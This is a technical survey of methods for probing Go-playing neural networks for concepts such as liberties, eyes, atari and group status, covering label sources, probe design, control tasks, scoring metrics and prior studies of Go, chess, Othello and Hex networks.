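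A library of solved eyes can supply many of these labels. Wolf and Pratola, in *A library of eyes in Go, II*, generated every eye surrounded by a single chain with up to 11 points inside, including all the ways stones of either colour could lie in it. The life-and-death program GoTools then evaluated each one for either side moving first, with 0 to 31 outside liberties, and with and without one extra eye. The 11-point eyes alone have about 199 million positions, which took three and a half days on a Pentium computer. Of these, 97.5% were unconditionally alive, compared with 19% of the eyes with four points inside. The library counts every arrangement of stones equally, so these percentages don't show how often each case occurs in play.

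The library also shows that the shape of an eye isn't always enough to determine its status. For one eye in the library, the attacker needs one ko threat to kill a group with three outside liberties and three threats to kill a group with four. A program therefore has to match the shape and count the outside liberties to look up a label. The library doesn't cover groups made of several chains, including groups with false eyes.

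### Who moves first, ko and seki

*2.3.8 Problems in the Rules of Life, Death, and Seki (1)*, part of a text on the theory of Go rules, notes that theorists have repeatedly tried and failed to define life and death directly and rigorously. *A library of eyes in Go, I* (Wolf, 2009) instead defines status by a procedure. GoTools searches the position twice, once with each side moving first. If the result depends on ko, it repeats the search, giving the losing side more ko threats each time, up to five.

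The result is a score for the side that moves first, from 6 for an unconditional win to −6 for an unconditional loss. A score of −1 means this side loses unless it has one more ko threat than the opponent, and so on down to −5. In the three-point corner, both sides score 6 when they move first, so the group is undecided. Once White has played B1, White scores 6 and Black −6, so the group is dead. If the defender needs one ko threat no matter who starts, the scores are −1 for the defender and 1 for the attacker.

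A single search per group, with the side to move playing first, labels the three-point corner alive when it is Black's turn and dead when it is White's. This label is legitimate, but it mixes the group's shape with whose turn it is, which the network receives as input. Running two searches, one with each side playing first, separates shape from turn and gives the classes alive, dead and undecided. Groups whose status depends on ko fit none of these classes well and are best left out of a first study.

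Bent four in the corner is one shape that is difficult even for this procedure. The straightforward search finds a ko, but players normally treat the group as dead, because the attacker can wait until the defender's ko threats are gone before starting the fight. Wolf received many error reports about this shape from users of GoTools and changed its rules for passing so that it counts the group as dead. The group's status in a real game still depends on the rules and the rest of the board.

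GoTools counts seki as life. This is reasonable if the label means "the opponent cannot capture this group", but it puts groups that have territory in the same class as groups that have none. Landman gives seki its own value, {1 | 2}. Black gets only one eye if Black moves first and two if White does, so neither player wants to start.

He also gives a way to label simple capturing races exactly. Suppose two groups without eyes are fighting only each other and every liberty is an ordinary one that takes one move to fill. Let s be the number of liberties they share and d the difference between their numbers of outside liberties. If s is at least 2, the race is a seki regardless of who moves first when

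|d| ≤ s − 2

For example, if both groups have three outside liberties and they share two, d = 0 and the race is a seki. If they share one, whoever moves first wins. A researcher can use the formula to generate seki positions with known labels, which are otherwise hard to collect because seki is rare in real games.

### Sources for status labels

Search can prove more groups safe than Benson's test. Niu and Müller's solver lets the defender answer every move, which is closer to real play. With up to 200 seconds per region, it proved 51.3% of the points safe in the amateur games and 49.5% in the professional's games. It doesn't handle seki and assumes that the attacker wins every ko, so it can't prove groups safe if they live by seki or ko. Most areas with more than 18 empty points were also too large for it.

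Solvers for life-and-death problems go further on single groups. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a solver on 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional player Cho Chikun. It solved 83 within five minutes each, while an earlier method had solved 11. The solver uses a small neural network to choose which moves to search, and this network misjudged some rare shapes. Such errors slow the search but do not make a finished proof wrong.

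Using these proofs as labels has two drawbacks. The 23 unsolved problems are probably harder than the others, so leaving them out makes the test set easier. A solution also proves only that at least one of the important stones survives. In one problem, White may have to sacrifice four stones to save the rest, so labelling all of White's stones alive would be wrong for those four.

Problem collections usually give moves as answers, so a researcher has to derive status labels from them. *TsuGO* (2026), a benchmark for language models, asks for the best first move in each problem. In a "Black to play and live" problem, a researcher can label the group undecided at the start and alive after the correct move. Labeling it dead after any other move is riskier. In at least two of Cho's problems, Shih and colleagues' solver found a second move that also lives. Cho's book treats one of these moves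 as a failure because it leaves Black with less territory, and doesn't mention the other. Collections also contain few settled groups, because those leave nothing to solve.

A strong engine can label any group in any position, so researchers often use one. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, for example, combines liberty counts with KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. But ownership can differ from status, because a player may give up a group that could have lived in order to gain more elsewhere. The engine will then correctly predict that the opponent ends up owning those points.

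The more serious problem is that the labels are circular if KataGo both provides them and is the network under study. The probe will be marked correct whenever it agrees with KataGo, even on groups that KataGo misjudges. Longer search reduces the number of wrong labels but doesn't remove the problem, because the same network evaluates the positions the search reaches. Labels from a different engine are better, though not independent. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu said he had seen the same misjudgement of cyclic groups in all four independently trained engines he tested.

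| Source | Reliable for | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Benson's test | Living chains | Leaves most living groups unproven |
| Niu and Müller's solver | Living groups in small enclosed areas | Leaves groups that live by ko or seki unproven, and most large areas |
| Wolf and Pratola's library | Eyes inside one chain, up to 11 points | Counts seki as life; omits groups of several chains |
| Shih and colleagues' solver | Single surrounded groups | Hard problems stay unsolved; some stones in a living group may die |
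| Problem collections | The status before and after the correct move | Some other moves may also work; few settled groups |
| Engine after long search | Broad coverage of ordinary positions | Shares the network's own mistakes; predicts ownership, not status |

A sensible procedure is to label positions with the solvers and the library wherever they give an answer. The test set should contain only proven labels, especially if the study is about the engine's mistakes. An engine from another project can label the remaining training positions, and the researcher can estimate its error rate by comparing its labels with the solvers' labels on groups that both can judge.

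### Fighting liberties and why to start with eyes

An accurate label can still be the wrong one to probe for if the network tracks a related quantity instead. In the same comment, Wu argued that a network probably tracks fighting liberties rather than literal liberties, because fighting liberties decide capturing races.

Without the stones on D1 and E1, the false-eye corner becomes a position like the one in Wu's example. Black has A2, B2, B1 and C2, White has A3, B3, C3 and D2, and Black's liberties are A1 and C1. White can't fill A1 until last, because it is an eye. If White plays C1 first, that stone's one liberty is D1, and Black captures it by playing there. White therefore has to play D1, then C1, then A1, so the fighting count is 3, while the literal count is 2.

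Wu added that the fighting count may not be a single number. A group might have four fighting liberties against one enemy group and six against another, if two of the six help only against the second. A ko can also make the count something other than a whole number. Flood fill can't produce such a label, and Wu's description isn't precise enough to program directly, so researchers would have to count by hand or write a small search for simple cases.

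A poor score on literal liberties may therefore mean that the network doesn't count well, that it tracks fighting liberties, or that it stores the literal count in a form a linear probe can't read. Comparing pairs of positions helps to distinguish these explanations. Adding a white stone on D1 in the example leaves the literal count at 2 but lowers the fighting count from 3 to 2. If the probe's prediction falls by about one, the network is probably tracking something like fighting liberties. If the probe is also wrong on chains in open space, where the two counts agree, fighting liberties can't explain the error. Wu pointed to positions in which Leela Zero failed to recognise that a large group was in atari, and concluded that networks learn rules of thumb that usually work rather than a general method of counting.

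Wu recommended studying eyes before liberties. An eye is either there or not, and a network only needs to count to two, because a group with two or more eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. The effect of an extra liberty depends on the groups nearby. Wu suspects that networks count the same eye twice around a ring. A network that did this would confidently classify a dead group as alive, which is easier to detect than a liberty count that is slightly too high.

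A first study of eyes could use single-point eyes from groups that pass Landman's topological test as positive cases and false eyes as negative cases. In both, stones of one colour occupy all the points next to the eye, so the probe has to use the diagonal points or the connections between chains to tell them apart. Including some of the rare living groups with false-looking eyes would show which of the two it uses.

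## Training and scoring a probe

A small linear probe trains in seconds once the activations are on disk. Most of the work goes into deciding which activations it reads, which positions test it and what its score has to beat. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample positions from many games, and put each game, with all its positions, into a training, validation or test set.
2. Run the frozen network on every position and save the activations after the first convolution and after each block.
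3. For each labelled chain or point, take out the activations that belong to it.
4. Fit one probe per concept and block on the training games. Use the validation games to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights.
5. Score each probe and its controls on the test games, once.

In the 19-block AlphaGo Zero design, each position yields 256 × 361 = 92,416 numbers per layer, or about 1.8 million for all 20 layers. At four bytes each, the numbers for 10,000 positions take up 74 gigabytes. Averaging over the points in each chain leaves only 256 numbers per layer, or about 20 kilobytes per chain for all 20 layers.

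### Choosing the probe's shape

The number of weights in a linear probe depends on how much of the board it reads. For a network with 256 channels:

| Probe | Weights, plus one bias |
|---|---|
| One point | 256 |
| Average over a chain | 256 |
| 3 by 3 window | 2,304 |
| 5 by 5 window | 6,400 |
| 7 by 7 window | 12,544 |
| Whole board | 92,416 |

With 10,000 training positions, the whole-board probe has about nine weights per position. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly, even random ones, whatever the network has computed. The whole-board probe also has to learn what an atari looks like separately at each of the 361 points. A one-point probe uses the same 256 weights everywhere, so training on an atari in one corner helps it recognise an atari in another.

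Liberties, atari and status belong to chains or groups, which usually cover several points. Averaging the activations over a chain's stones keeps the probe at 256 weights. Because the probe is linear, this is the same as scoring each stone separately and averaging the scores:

w · ā + b = (1/n) Σ (w · aᵢ + b)

where n is the number of stones, aᵢ holds the activations at stone i and ā is their average. Suppose the activations at each stone recorded only the empty points next to that stone. A straight chain of two stones in open space would average 3, and one of ten stones would average 2.2, although the first has 6 liberties and the second has 22. An averaging probe can therefore count liberties properly only if the network has already combined the counts along the chain. It could still do better than chance by treating a low average as a sign of a long chain, so the researcher should check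 how well chain size alone predicts the label.

Small windows are useful when the network might store a fact beside the stone it concerns. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared window sizes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on an 8 by 8 grid. For each square, a probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or that the agent would never step onto it again. The agent's layers have 32 channels, so the one-square probe had 160 weights for the five possible answers and the 3 by 3 probe had 1,440.

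Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, the average over the five answers of a score that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. On the agent's last layer, the one-square probe scored about 0.85 and the 3 by 3 probe 0.90. On the raw puzzle grid, the same probes scored 0.23 and 0.46. The larger window raised the score only slightly on the agent's layer, which suggests that the agent stores the information at the square itself. It doubled the score on the raw grid because the larger probe could compute part of the answer itself.

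A 3 by 3 probe can count a lone stone's liberties exactly from a grid that marks the empty points, using a weight of 1 on each of the four adjacent points and 0 elsewhere. High accuracy on single stones with a 3 by 3 probe therefore isn't evidence that the network computes liberties.

More weights don't guarantee a better score either. Bush and colleagues also trained whole-board probes with 10,240 weights to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes only slightly beat the raw-grid baseline, and the researchers concluded that the agent doesn't store its plan as a list of future actions. For a first study of Go, a one-point probe for eyes and a chain average for atari, liberties and status are sensible defaults.

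### The Othello case and nonlinear probes

Early linear probes for Othello failed because of their labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, only a little better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

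Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the probe's labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty" while keeping the same network. This raised the linear probe's best accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% that the nonlinear probe reached with the old labels.

A short calculation shows why the old labels were so hard for a linear probe. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe computes

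w₁m + w₂t + b

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases (m = t = 1 and m = t = −1) add up to 2b, so b has to be positive. The two white cases also add up to 2b, so b has to be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both, while a hidden layer can combine m and t easily.

Go labels can have the same problem. The label "Black's chain is in atari" mixes the atari with whose turn it is, because networks of the AlphaGo Zero type receive the stones as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. It is better to label each chain as in atari or not, and to train separate probes for own and opposing chains in case the network keeps them in different channels. Separate probes matter even more for status labels from a single search, because those labels depend on whose turn it is.

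Relabelling should come before any nonlinear probe, since it takes almost no extra work. If several sensible labels fail, a probe with a small hidden layer is justified. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, a language model, for English grammar. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and one with a 1,000-unit hidden layer was 97.3% accurate, so the extra capacity made almost no difference. For the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, the hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%. A nonlinear probe remained the most accurate on that task even with settings chosen to limit memorising.

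Increasing a probe's capacity can also introduce mistakes. In the part-of-speech task, the larger probe often labelled the first word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." correctly but labelled "Systems" as a plural name, apparently by combining "is a name" with "ends in s". A large probe on a Go network could similarly combine "small chain" with "many enemy stones nearby" and wrongly label the chain as in atari.

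### Baselines and controls

A probe's score needs at least two comparisons, one to show that the network computed the feature and another to rule out the possibility that the probe computed it itself.

One baseline is the same probe trained on the network's input, the raw board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used this baseline for a network that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They treated the board as layer zero and trained a probe on it like any other layer. For a one-point probe in Go, this baseline is too easy to beat. On Leela Zero's input, the probe reads 18 numbers, which give the stone's colour and recent history but do not describe its neighbours. Almost any activation would do better, because a convolution has already mixed in the surrounding points. A probe on a 7 by 7 window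 of the raw board, with 882 weights, is a fairer baseline, and so is a probe that receives only the chain's size and its distance from the edge.

The second baseline is an untrained network with the same design and random weights. Its convolutions also mix neighbouring points, in arbitrary proportions, so a one-point probe may recover the liberties of small chains from it. If the probe is no more accurate on the trained network, it has not detected anything that training added. However, similar accuracy does not show that training added nothing. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech was 96.3% accurate on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but they could distinguish the two using control labels.

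**Control labels.** Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned such a rule, so a probe that scores well on it must have memorised the words. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*:

| Probe for parts of speech | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
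|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual remedy at the time, which switches off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, so the two similar accuracies had different causes. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe can use it as a shortcut.

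In a Go study, local patterns of stones can take the place of words. The eight points around a stone can each hold a friendly stone, an enemy stone or nothing, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 patterns away from the edge. The researcher gives each pattern a random "yes" or "no", with as many "yes" labels overall as there are real ataris, and trains the same probe to predict them. This test matters most in the early blocks, where the activations are still close to the raw stones and the probe can recognise patterns most easily.

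*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language, since the best model for it simply memorises and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on control labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, while the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that a network can't encode random labels. If the activations identify each word clearly, even a weak probe can look up its random tag.

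A convolutional network may identify local patterns just as clearly, so a high control score on an early block doesn't prove that the probe is too powerful. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probe shapes on the same block. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorised labels take more bits than labels that follow a simple rule, and the paper reports that this method doesn't need the careful choice of probe settings that selectivity does.

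*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the same formula for selectivity, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to AUC, subtracting the control probe's AUC from the real probe's. The second paper probes language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning. Because a probe could be detecting only the position, one of the controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control, by 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for the other. In Go, shuffling the atari labels among chains of the same size would show whether a probe detects more than size.

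**Control boards.** Lovering and colleagues moved every cell of the Hex board to a random new place, the same way for every board, and kept the original labels. They then trained a probe on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns have no meaning in Hex, so a probe that still succeeds isn't relying on what the network learned about the game. This control is harder to use in Go. Hex has no captures, but scrambling a Go position would often leave stones without liberties, which the rules would have removed. A poor score on such boards might only mean that the network wasn't trained on anything like them, so the untrained network is a safer control for Go.

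### Scoring across blocks and training time

The most complete model for such a study comes from chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed every layer of a chess network at many points during a million training steps. Each of its 20 layers has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, and because many of their concepts describe the whole position, their probes read all of them. To prevent overfitting, they used sparse regression, which minimises

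(1/N) Σ (w · aₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

Here aₙ holds the activations for position n, cₙ is the true value of the concept and N is the number of positions. The second term penalizes nonzero weights, so most weights end up at zero and the probe relies on a small part of the layer. A larger λ makes the probe sparser, and McGrath and colleagues chose λ for each regression on a validation set. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the prediction through the sigmoid function first.

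They scored numerical concepts by

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − ĉₙ)² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²

where ĉₙ is the prediction and c̄ is the average true value. Suppose three chains have 2, 4 and 6 liberties and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so r² is 0.75. A probe that always predicted 4 would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts they trained and tested on equal numbers of each answer and rescaled accuracy as 2 × accuracy − 1, which is also 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Their controls were a probe on the network's input and a probe for random numbers.

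Each concept then has a grid of scores by layer and training step, which shows where in the network and when in training the concept becomes readable. McGrath and colleagues used the same human games for every checkpoint, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the positions. For Go, KataGo's 20-block networks from 2020 would provide the checkpoints for such a grid. The probing takes modest compute. Lovering and colleagues used about 24 GPU-hours in total to probe 21 checkpoints of a Hex network and run separate tests of its play.

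Scores in these grids often rise through the blocks and then fall. In well-trained versions of the chess network, the scores for threats and for the difference in pieces peaked early and dropped sharply in later layers. The network may have used this information in an intermediate step and then discarded it, or later layers may have stored it nonlinearly. Researchers who probed only the last block would miss this information. The same pattern could appear in Go for atari, which matters for calculating captures but which the output layers may not need in that form.

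A sparse probe can miss information about concepts tied to places on the board. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is positive wherever the opponent's queen can be captured. A sparse probe might keep the weights only for squares where this happens often and miss captures elsewhere, even though the channel is perfectly informative. The problem would be worse in Go, which has 361 points to chess's 64 squares. The one-point and chain-average probes avoid it by sharing weights across the board, so McGrath and colleagues' grid is a better template for Go than their whole-board regression.

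Their method of analysing errors is also worth copying. They took the positions where a probe for the evaluation of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. The probe was responding to the capture, while Stockfish uses search to resolve exchanges. For Go, the researcher would list the chains with the largest errors and look for shared features, such as size, bends or a nearby ko.

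### Rare concepts

Accuracy and AUC can differ on a rare concept. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 chains, 400 of them in atari, a probe that always answers "no" is right 96% of the time. Its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every chain the same score. Every pair of one chain in atari and one not in atari is therefore a tie, and ties count as half.

Now suppose a better probe flags 500 chains, of which 300 really are in atari. Its accuracy is 97%, barely higher, although it has found three-quarters of the ataris. Treated as a plain yes-or-no score, its AUC is about 0.86. But 200 of its 500 alarms are false. The share of alarms that are right is its precision, 0.60, and the share of ataris found is its recall, 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

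F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

AUC is the better measure for comparing blocks because it doesn't depend on how rare the concept is. Precision matters when the probe is used to give warnings. Balancing the data, as in the chess study, makes accuracy meaningful but hides false alarms. On equal numbers of ataris and non-ataris, the same probe would be 86% accurate, even though two in five of its warnings in real games were wrong.

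A probe can score well on a common class and still fail on others. In the Sokoban results, the one-square probe on the raw grid had an F1 of 0.90 for "never" and 0 for three of the four directions. Nanda and colleagues switched from accuracy to F1 when they probed for discs that had just been flipped, because most discs aren't flipped on any one move.

### Common errors

Splitting positions at random can inflate a probe's score. A Go position usually changes by one stone per move, so a chain that stays in atari for 20 moves appears in 20 nearly identical examples. If these are divided between the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising the chain instead of atari. Li and colleagues split their pairs of activations and labels at random, four to one. The Othello result doesn't depend on this split, because Nanda and colleagues reached 99.6% on 1,000 held-out games. McGrath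 and colleagues removed duplicate positions but also sampled by position instead of by game. The overlap was probably harmless, because they drew about 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, roughly one per game.

If there is a leak, a probe's score falls when the researcher splits the data again by game, and the largest probes' scores usually fall furthest. The researcher can also test for a leak directly by giving every game a random "yes" or "no" label and training a probe to predict it from any position in that game. With a clean split, the probe's AUC stays near 0.5, and a clearly higher AUC means that positions from the same game are in both the training and test sets. Rotated and mirrored copies of a position also have to be in the same set as the game they come from.

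Counting each stone as one example gives large chains too much influence on the score. In a position with 20 single stones and one chain of 40, the chain supplies two-thirds of the data. The score then depends on a handful of chains, and it changes noticeably if the researcher counts each chain once. It also looks more precise than it is, since the 40 stones of one chain aren't independent observations. Repeating the training from different random starts doesn't reveal this imprecision. Bush and colleagues did so five times and the F1 scores for the agent's layers varied by less than 0.002, but that variation measures only how much the starting weights matter. Resampling whole games gives a realistic margin of error.

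If each chain counts once, small chains dominate the score because they are far more numerous, and they are also easier to predict. The researcher should report the score separately by chain size, which is also needed to test Wu's remark about large groups.

Testing only on ordinary positions is the hardest error to notice, because the probe's scores all look good. Suppose a probe for eyes has learned to recognise an empty point with friendly stones on all sides. Most such points in ordinary games are real eyes, so the probe scores well on new games too. McGrath and colleagues point out that held-out data can show that what a probe learned carries over to new positions, but not whether it learned the concept or a shortcut. Two signs of a shortcut are a raw-board baseline that scores nearly as well and a sharp drop in the probe's score on positions where the shortcut and the concept disagree,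 such as false eyes, bent chains, sekis and rings.

Such positions are too rare in games to affect the average, so a researcher has to collect or build them. Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each Hex concept. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces, then made the negative examples by scattering the pattern's own pieces, so that positive and negative boards had the same number of pieces. A Go version could use pairs of positions that differ by one stone, with an eye real in one and false in the other. Built positions look unlike real games, which may lower the score for reasons unrelated to eyes, so they belong in a separately scored test set.

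## What probes have found, and in which layers

In networks that play whole games, linear probes have scored highly at detecting eyes, but researchers have tested atari and life-and-death status only through the words of human commentators. Both results come from a 2022 study by Tomlin and colleagues, which remains the main source on which layers of a Go network represent which concepts.

### Labels from rules and labels from comments

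The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players from 1994 to 2016. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 reviewed games. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

The study used two sets of labels. For the first, a program checked the board for eyes, walls (rows of at least four stones of one colour), cuts (moves that stop the opponent from joining two groups on the next move) and moves that start or continue a ladder. The second recorded which of 30 common Go terms, such as "atari", "eye" and "alive", appeared in each comment. Sixty ordinary words, including "white", "good" and "answer", served as controls.

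They probed ELF OpenGo and a network they had trained to imitate players' moves. The imitation network used Clark and Storkey's design, was trained on 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu on the Online Go Server, a good amateur level.

Tomlin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for every label at every layer, including the raw board, with 10-fold cross-validation. They averaged the AUC over the ten folds and reported the average from the best layer. Choosing the best layer by its score inflates the results slightly, but the control words' scores were chosen the same way.

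The labels computed from the board were easy to predict, with a mean AUC of 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo. The Go terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70. On the imitation network and ELF OpenGo respectively, "atari" scored 0.69 and 0.73, "eye" 0.67 and 0.73, "alive" 0.63 and 0.67, and "life" 0.62 and 0.63. Go terms were still significantly easier to predict than the control words, and significantly easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it.

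In both networks, the rule-based labels were easiest to read from early layers, and most of the words from comments were easiest to read from middle or late ones. In ELF OpenGo, the scores for words tended to fall again in the final layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that comments describe abstract patterns that simple rules can't capture and that a network computes in later layers.

The results also fit another explanation. Comments often judge the move just played or suggest a better one, and the later layers of a policy network are close to the output, which selects a move. A word like "overplay", which criticises a move as too aggressive, may be easiest to predict from those layers because the network has already computed which moves are good.

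### Why the word scores are hard to interpret

A comment that contains the word "atari" is a poor substitute for an atari on the board. Suppose that 20% of positions contain an atari, that commentators use the word in 10% of those positions, and that they also use it in 1% of the others, for example when discussing a variation (all invented figures). Then 71% of the comments with the word belong to a position with an atari, compared with 19% of the comments without it. A probe that detected atari perfectly would reach an AUC of only

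½ × (1 + 0.71 − 0.19) = 0.76

ELF OpenGo's 0.73 is therefore compatible with activations that encode either every atari on the board or something commentators associate with the word, such as close fighting.

The word labels for status are worse. "This group is not alive" contains the word "alive", so the label records that the commentator discussed whether a group lives, but not the answer. It also doesn't identify which group, and a position usually contains several. The scores for "alive" and "life" therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a network represents which groups are dead.

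A probe's score can depend more on the choice of word than on the concept. "Me", a Japanese term for an eye that players also use in English, scored only 0.62 on ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.73 for "eye", probably because it is also an English pronoun. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 on the imitation network and 0.89 on ELF OpenGo, higher than "ko", "atari" or "eye". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the word correlates with certain Go concepts. "Fuseki", the word for the opening, scored 0.85 and 0.84 on the same two networks, and a probe could probably predict it largely from the number of stones on the board.

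The two networks also had nearly the same score for each word, with a correlation of 0.97. One network plays at amateur level, while the engine built on the other beat top professionals. If the probes measured how well a network judges atari or life-and-death status, the scores should differ more, so they probably depend mostly on how consistently people use each word.

"Atari" and "eye" are among the few words with a noticeable gap between the imitation network and ELF OpenGo. Tomlin and colleagues point out that the networks' inputs encode ko and liberties differently, which might explain the gap. But the imitation network scored lower on "atari" even though its input marks every stone with one liberty, which should help it. ELF OpenGo may have scored higher because its input includes recent positions, which reveal the move just played, and the comment is often about that move. Tomlin and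 colleagues also mention playing strength as a possible but unconfirmed cause.

They don't say whether they kept all positions from one game in the same fold. If they didn't, a probe could have learned to recognise a game and its reviewer's favourite words. That would also have raised the scores of the control words, most of which remained unpredictable, so such a leak can't account for much of the result.

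### What the rule-based scores cover

Tomlin and colleagues didn't include atari among the rule-based labels, although a flood fill could have computed it. The closest is the ladder label, which requires a friendly chain in atari that can extend to exactly two liberties. It was by far the hardest of the four rule-based labels to predict on both networks. They link this to the trouble that Go networks are known to have with ladders. Their imitation network often misplayed ladders, and its probe scored lower on them than ELF OpenGo's.

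The link is loose, because the label doesn't depend on whether the ladder works. Predicting it is a matter of counting liberties. The low score may therefore be the best available hint about how these networks encode liberties. The averages also put a limit on how low it can be. An AUC can't exceed 1, so even if the other three labels had perfect scores, the ladder score on the imitation network would have to be at least

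4 × 0.96 − 3 = 0.84

and on ELF OpenGo at least 0.92, give or take rounding. Ladders were hard only in comparison with the other labels.

The same reasoning gives a minimum score for eyes. If cuts and walls both scored 1, the scores for eyes and ladders would add up to 4 × 0.96 − 2 = 1.84. Eyes scored higher than ladders, so they scored at least 0.92 on the imitation network. The same calculation gives at least 0.96 on ELF OpenGo, where the word "eye" scored only 0.73, which shows how much lower the score is when the labels come from comments.

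The meaning of the eye score depends on what the probe had to predict, which Tomlin and colleagues describe in two ways. In their main text, each position has one list of yes-or-no labels, so the eye label would mean that there is an eye somewhere on the board. In their appendix, the ladder label applies to single points and cuts are defined as moves, which also have a location. The documentation of *go-probe*, their released code, describes one score for each fold, layer and label, which fits either version. The whole-board version seems more likely, because they handled both sets of labels in the same way and a comment belongs to a whole position.

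If the label only records whether there is an eye anywhere on the board, a probe could score well without finding any eyes. Games start with no eyes and usually have several by the end. If the first eye appeared at move 60 in every game (an invented figure), a probe that only counted stones would predict the label almost perfectly. A whole-board label for walls has the same problem, since most positions after the opening probably contain four stones of one colour in a row. To rule this out, a researcher could compare positions with the same number of stones, or train a control probe on that number alone.

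If each point had its own label, the score would be evidence that the networks encode where eyes are, though only of a simple kind. A probe can recognise an empty point with friendly stones on all four sides from its immediate neighbours, which a single 3 by 3 convolution covers.

High scores in early layers are unsurprising because all four labels can be computed with simple rules, and most depend only on nearby stones. A linear probe can therefore read them after only a few convolutional layers. It can read the number of stones even earlier, from the raw board. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, but Tomlin and colleagues report one only for words.

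Wu's experiments from late 2017 and 2018 help explain why ladders are harder. He trained small networks directly to mark the stones that a ladder can capture. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders extending about ten points, which is close to the furthest that convolutions of that depth can reach. Near that limit, the networks gave a working ladder a probability of about 70% instead of more than 95%.

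Networks trained to predict human moves didn't learn ladders in the same way, even after Wu added a block that carries information along the diagonals. He suspected that human games give too little signal, because whether players start a ladder is strongly correlated with whether it works. So a low probe score on ladders may mean that the training data gave too little signal to learn them, even though the network's design would allow it.

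### A transformer trained on life-and-death problems

Yang, Meng and Wen trained a GPT-style transformer on life-and-death problems, where eyes and status matter in every position, and probed its activations. The model receives the board as a sequence of symbols and predicts the next move, and it was not given the rules of Go. In a 2026 article in the journal *AI*, they report that the activations contain structured information about liberties, eyes and the status of groups.

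The abstract doesn't give scores for these probes or name the layers. Its two percentages, 94.7% for correct sequences and 92.1% for valid outcomes, measure the model's answers to the problems. A model could answer well while storing liberties in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Their method, the Multi-Aspect World Probe, separates the concepts into orthogonal directions, meaning directions at right angles to each other. If w₁ is the direction for eyes and w₂ the direction for liberties, then w₁ · w₂ = 0. An experimenter can add any amount t of the eye direction to the activations a without changing the liberty reading:

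w₂ · (a + t w₁) = w₂ · a

This is useful for experiments that change one concept at a time, but the right angles may come from the method rather than the model. An empty one-point eye is also a liberty of the chains around it, so the two concepts overlap in real positions. A method that forces them apart could split information that the model keeps together.

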